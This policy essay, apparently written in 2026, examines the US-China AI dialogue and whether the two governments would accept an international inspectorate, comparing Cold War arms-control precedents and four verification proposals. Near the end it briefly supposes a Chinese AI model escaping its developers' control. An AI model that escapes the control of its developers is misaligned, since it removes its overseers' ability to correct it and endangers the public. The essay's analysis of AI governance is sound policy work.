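Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI. Officials had held no such talks for two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026).

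The governments also approached their earlier talks differently. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China treating them as a way to steady the whole relationship, rather like its climate talks with Washington. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

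When Xi visited Washington in September, the two leaders agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They published little about how the channel would work, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but *Urgent* (2026), a report of the agreement by China's state news agency, Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

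Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent was more encouraging in a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two countries to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command of them.

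After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but it describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement seems to extend one from November 2024 that covered only AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

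None of these agreements, as the two governments have described them, provides for verification. The incident channel depends on each government to report its own accidents, so a government could hide one by not reporting it. By comparing test methods, each country would learn how the other examines a model, but not what it found. Inspectors could do little to verify the military pledge, even if the two leaders had provided for them. They would need to see inside command systems, which are among a country's most closely guarded secrets, and an officer who approved every computer recommendation within seconds would still count as a human involved in the decision.

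Like the US-China dialogue on AI, the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972 could not settle disputes, but it had a treaty with definite limits to discuss. The AI dialogue has no such treaty, and the United States and China have not yet agreed on anything an inspectorate could check. The lack of an inspectorate is therefore weak evidence that they would refuse one.

### China's record with inspectors

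China has accepted international inspection where it gave up little or had something to gain. Like the other recognised nuclear powers, it lets the IAEA inspect civil nuclear plants that China has chosen. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors also check the destruction of chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. Japan has to pay for that work, so China has good reason to want it inspected.

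The talks on the 1996 nuclear test ban are more revealing, because that treaty affected China's own weapons. Chinese negotiators objected to letting a country demand an on-site inspection based on evidence from its own satellites and other national technical means. They argued that few countries had good ones and that those few could use them selectively or as an excuse for spying. China wanted requests to be based on data from the treaty's international network. At one stage it also proposed adding satellites to that network, which would have given every member some of the information the United States already collected.

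China lost the argument over national technical means, since the treaty lets governments use them alongside the international data. China did better on the number of votes needed to approve an inspection. The United States wanted a simple majority of the 51-member council (26), China wanted two-thirds (34), and they settled on 30. China signed the treaty but has not ratified it.

An incident in 1993, shortly before those talks began, gave China good reason to distrust American intelligence. The United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff, Saudi officials searched the ship in a Saudi port with American experts advising them and found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise.

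In that case a third party protected the accused country from its rival's mistake, and China accepted one. But China had nothing to hide on the *Yinhe*, and the inspectors searched a merchant ship rather than a missile base. China's record suggests that it objects more to a rival's secret evidence than to outside inspectors, but that it still wants to make it hard for inspectors to enter its territory.

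### Who would gain from shared evidence

An international system for AI, like the proposed UN satellite agency, should appeal most to countries whose own intelligence gathering is poor. It is harder to say whether the United States or China is weaker in this respect.

The United States is probably ahead in secret intelligence, and it has an extra source in the chip trade. American and allied firms still make most of the best AI chips and the machines that produce them, so sales records help analysts estimate what China has. That source is becoming less useful because American sales records do not cover the data centres that China fills with Huawei chips. Bessent said in November that China was placing few orders for the best Nvidia chip it could legally buy, because it wanted to build its own supply.

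China has its own observation satellites and can learn much about the United States from building permits, company accounts and newspapers. American analysts lack equally open sources on China, so China, like the Soviet Union before it, has reason to be wary of inspection.

The United States would therefore learn more about Chinese data centres, while China would get evidence it could show to other countries if Washington accused it on secret grounds, as happened with the *Yinhe*. But China could be less willing to share information because an accurate count of its computing power would confirm how far behind it was. Khrushchev had a similar reason to hide how few missiles he had in 1961. Countries with neither large AI companies nor large intelligence services would benefit most clearly, but they have the least influence over what Washington and Beijing sign.

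### The old objections in new hands

In 1959 Moscow complained that Westerners ran the main international organisations, but Washington would now be more likely to object to who ran a UN agency for AI. Most UN members are developing countries, and China has spent years offering many of them technology and investment, so American officials would expect to lose votes in the agency, as they began to in the UN in 1961.

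A smaller body of experts would avoid that problem but would be hard to staff from neutral countries, because few people outside the United States and China have trained the largest models. Britain has a government institute that tests advanced AI, but Beijing would hardly regard an American ally as neutral. Countries such as Singapore or Switzerland would be easier to accept, but they might have to borrow specialists and computers from one of the rivals, which would create the same risk of spying as in Iraq.

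Governments may want to judge compliance themselves even more than they did for missiles, because a mistake could do more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 10 points from an agreement but would lose 50 if its rival cheated and the judge missed it. The agreement is worth joining if the chance of undetected cheating is below 20 per cent. If the rival could turn a secret lead into a permanent one, and the loss were 500 points, the chance would have to be below 2 per cent. Daley similarly argues that the leading country would have little reason to join a monitoring system if it expected its lead to be decisive. Bessent's remark about being in the lead suggests that Washington would at least think about it that way.

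The United States can also respond to Chinese behaviour without anyone's permission. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, it tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. If an outside body certified China's good behaviour, Beijing and American companies that want to sell in China would have an argument for lifting those controls. Washington would then be defending its main source of pressure against a verdict it had agreed to respect. The Reagan administration would have faced similar trouble if a tribunal had ruled on its missile defence programme.

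### Four proposals

Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the work. Daley's treaty secretariat would belong to both governments. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency to harmonise and monitor national AI regulation. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, each country would send inspectors to the other's companies. Shih and colleagues discuss developing verification tools that both countries trust.

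| Arrangement | Who collects evidence | Who judges | Cold War objection it meets | Objection it leaves standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint secretariat (Daley) | Chip operators keep records and the secretariat checks them | The two governments, using a definition of serious breach agreed in advance | Neither side has to trust a neutral official | The two governments can disagree and block a finding |
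| Agency modelled on nuclear safeguards (Belfield) | National regulators, monitored by the agency | The agency's board, if it follows the IAEA | A country too small to inspect others gets reliable information | The great powers could be outvoted, and would lose control of the verdict |
| Reciprocal checks (AI Frontiers) | Each rival's own inspectors | Each government for itself | Nobody else decides | Inspectors take home the secrets they see |
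| Jointly developed tools (Shih and colleagues) | Equipment and methods that both sides have tested | Whoever the agreement chooses | Neither side has to trust equipment that its rival built alone | The tools cannot decide how serious a breach is |

The joint secretariat could deadlock, as the Korean armistice commission did. To prevent this, Daley proposes defining a serious breach and its consequences in advance. For example, the agreement might treat an operator as in breach if it withheld its records for 30 days, whatever the reason. The secretariat would then only have to establish how long the records had been withheld. This would work for simple failures, but not for a dispute about purpose, like the one over Krasnoyarsk.

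The safeguards model has been popular since 2023, when three of OpenAI's founders called for an IAEA-style body for superintelligence (Klein and Patrick 2024). Its supporters disagree about how much power the body should have. Belfield's agency would oversee national regulators, so an American company would still deal mainly with American officials. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes much further. It proposes audits of developers' models, security and management above a set amount of computation. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. The power to pause projects is closer to what the Baruch Plan proposed than to the IAEA's powers. The Trump administration would almost certainly refuse it, and it is hard to imagine Beijing letting foreign institutes halt a Chinese project.

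Reciprocal checks have the best record between rivals, and they let each government draw its own conclusions. But they do not help protect secrets, which is the harder problem for AI. A country could reduce its exposure by letting the rival's inspectors examine only equipment and results that both sides had agreed on, which would require joint tools.

Work on those tools could start before the governments agree on anything else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of research by how likely co-operation is to spread dangerous abilities or secrets, and finds verification methods among the more suitable. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. Concrete claims would also leave a judge with less to decide. Two governments could argue for years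 about whether a rival was developing "dangerous AI", but they could probably agree on whether a particular cluster had exceeded a limit on computation. Negotiators would still have to settle the argument about danger when they chose the limit.

### Why AI might turn out differently

Private companies built the leading AI models and already let outsiders test them, whereas governments and their contractors built nuclear missiles, which no private customer wanted. American and British government institutes evaluate models from American companies. Draft bills from US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would create private auditors called independent verification organisations, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support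 tools for deliberately pacing AI development. If inspection becomes a normal business expense for AI companies, an international inspector might seem like another auditor.

The 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent. American chemical manufacturers supported it even though it sent international inspectors into their plants, and the Senate approved it. But Congress would probably want the same national security exception for AI that it wrote into the chemical weapons law. The way AI companies treat today's evaluators is also a poor guide to how they would treat foreign inspectors. Today's evaluators come from the company's own government or a close ally, or have a contract with the company, and they examine whether a model is safe to release. A treaty inspector would check whether the company's government had complied with the treaty, and might report to Beijing.

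Companies can also ask for verification without facing the political consequences of accepting it. They may expect a treaty to slow their competitors, and some sincerely fear what they are building. Whatever their motive, the government decides who enters their facilities when national security is involved. Beijing has even more control over Chinese companies, so private ownership there is unlikely to get inspectors in if the state objects.

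A better argument for an international body is that AI chips sit in data centres in many countries and developers can rent computing power abroad, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave large gaps. Daley acknowledges that a working system would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to verify the limits. The case for a common inspectorate would grow stronger as more countries joined such a coalition.

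The nuclear record only partly supports the idea that the two countries would accept an outside judge, because the IAEA inspects American and Chinese plants only by invitation. Washington and Beijing could easily adopt a similar arrangement for AI, in which an agency monitors the countries that host chips and the two powers monitor each other. The United States might not even want the agency, since it can already attach conditions to the chips its companies sell abroad.

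The strongest argument that the United States and China would accept an outside judge is that both could be harmed if either lost control of its AI. Missiles do not launch themselves, so each Cold War superpower mainly feared what the other's leaders would do, whereas losing control of AI would be an accident. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control, Beijing would want to know quickly, and would have less reason to resent a foreigner who noticed first, because reporting an accident would not accuse it of bad faith.

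Both governments appear to see some of this. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that both want to be able to manage a crisis that crosses borders, and that Chinese officials worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. This last concern is new, since Moscow never complained that Washington had too little control over its own missile makers.

But both superpowers also feared an accidental nuclear war. In response, they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in 1963 and later agreed on rules about accidents and missile tests, all without an inspectorate. The incident channel of 2026 closely follows that pattern. A shared fear gives governments a reason to warn each other, but not to let a third party judge whether the warnings are honest.

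Fear can also push governments to compete. Bessent said in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks its rival is careless may conclude that it should stay ahead to keep the most powerful models in safer hands, and both governments can reason this way about each other.

Outsiders might have a better chance of investigating after an accident, when each country would want to know whether the other's explanation was true, but even that could be difficult. In 2021 a World Health Organization team studied the origins of Covid-19 in Wuhan alongside Chinese scientists, and its members said they could not obtain raw data on early patients. When the organisation proposed a second study that would include audits of laboratories, Beijing rejected the plan. By then American politicians were accusing a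 Wuhan laboratory of causing the pandemic, so an audit looked like an attempt to establish guilt. A serious AI accident would probably lead to accusations just as quickly, and governments would be more likely to admit investigators if they had agreed on the terms beforehand.
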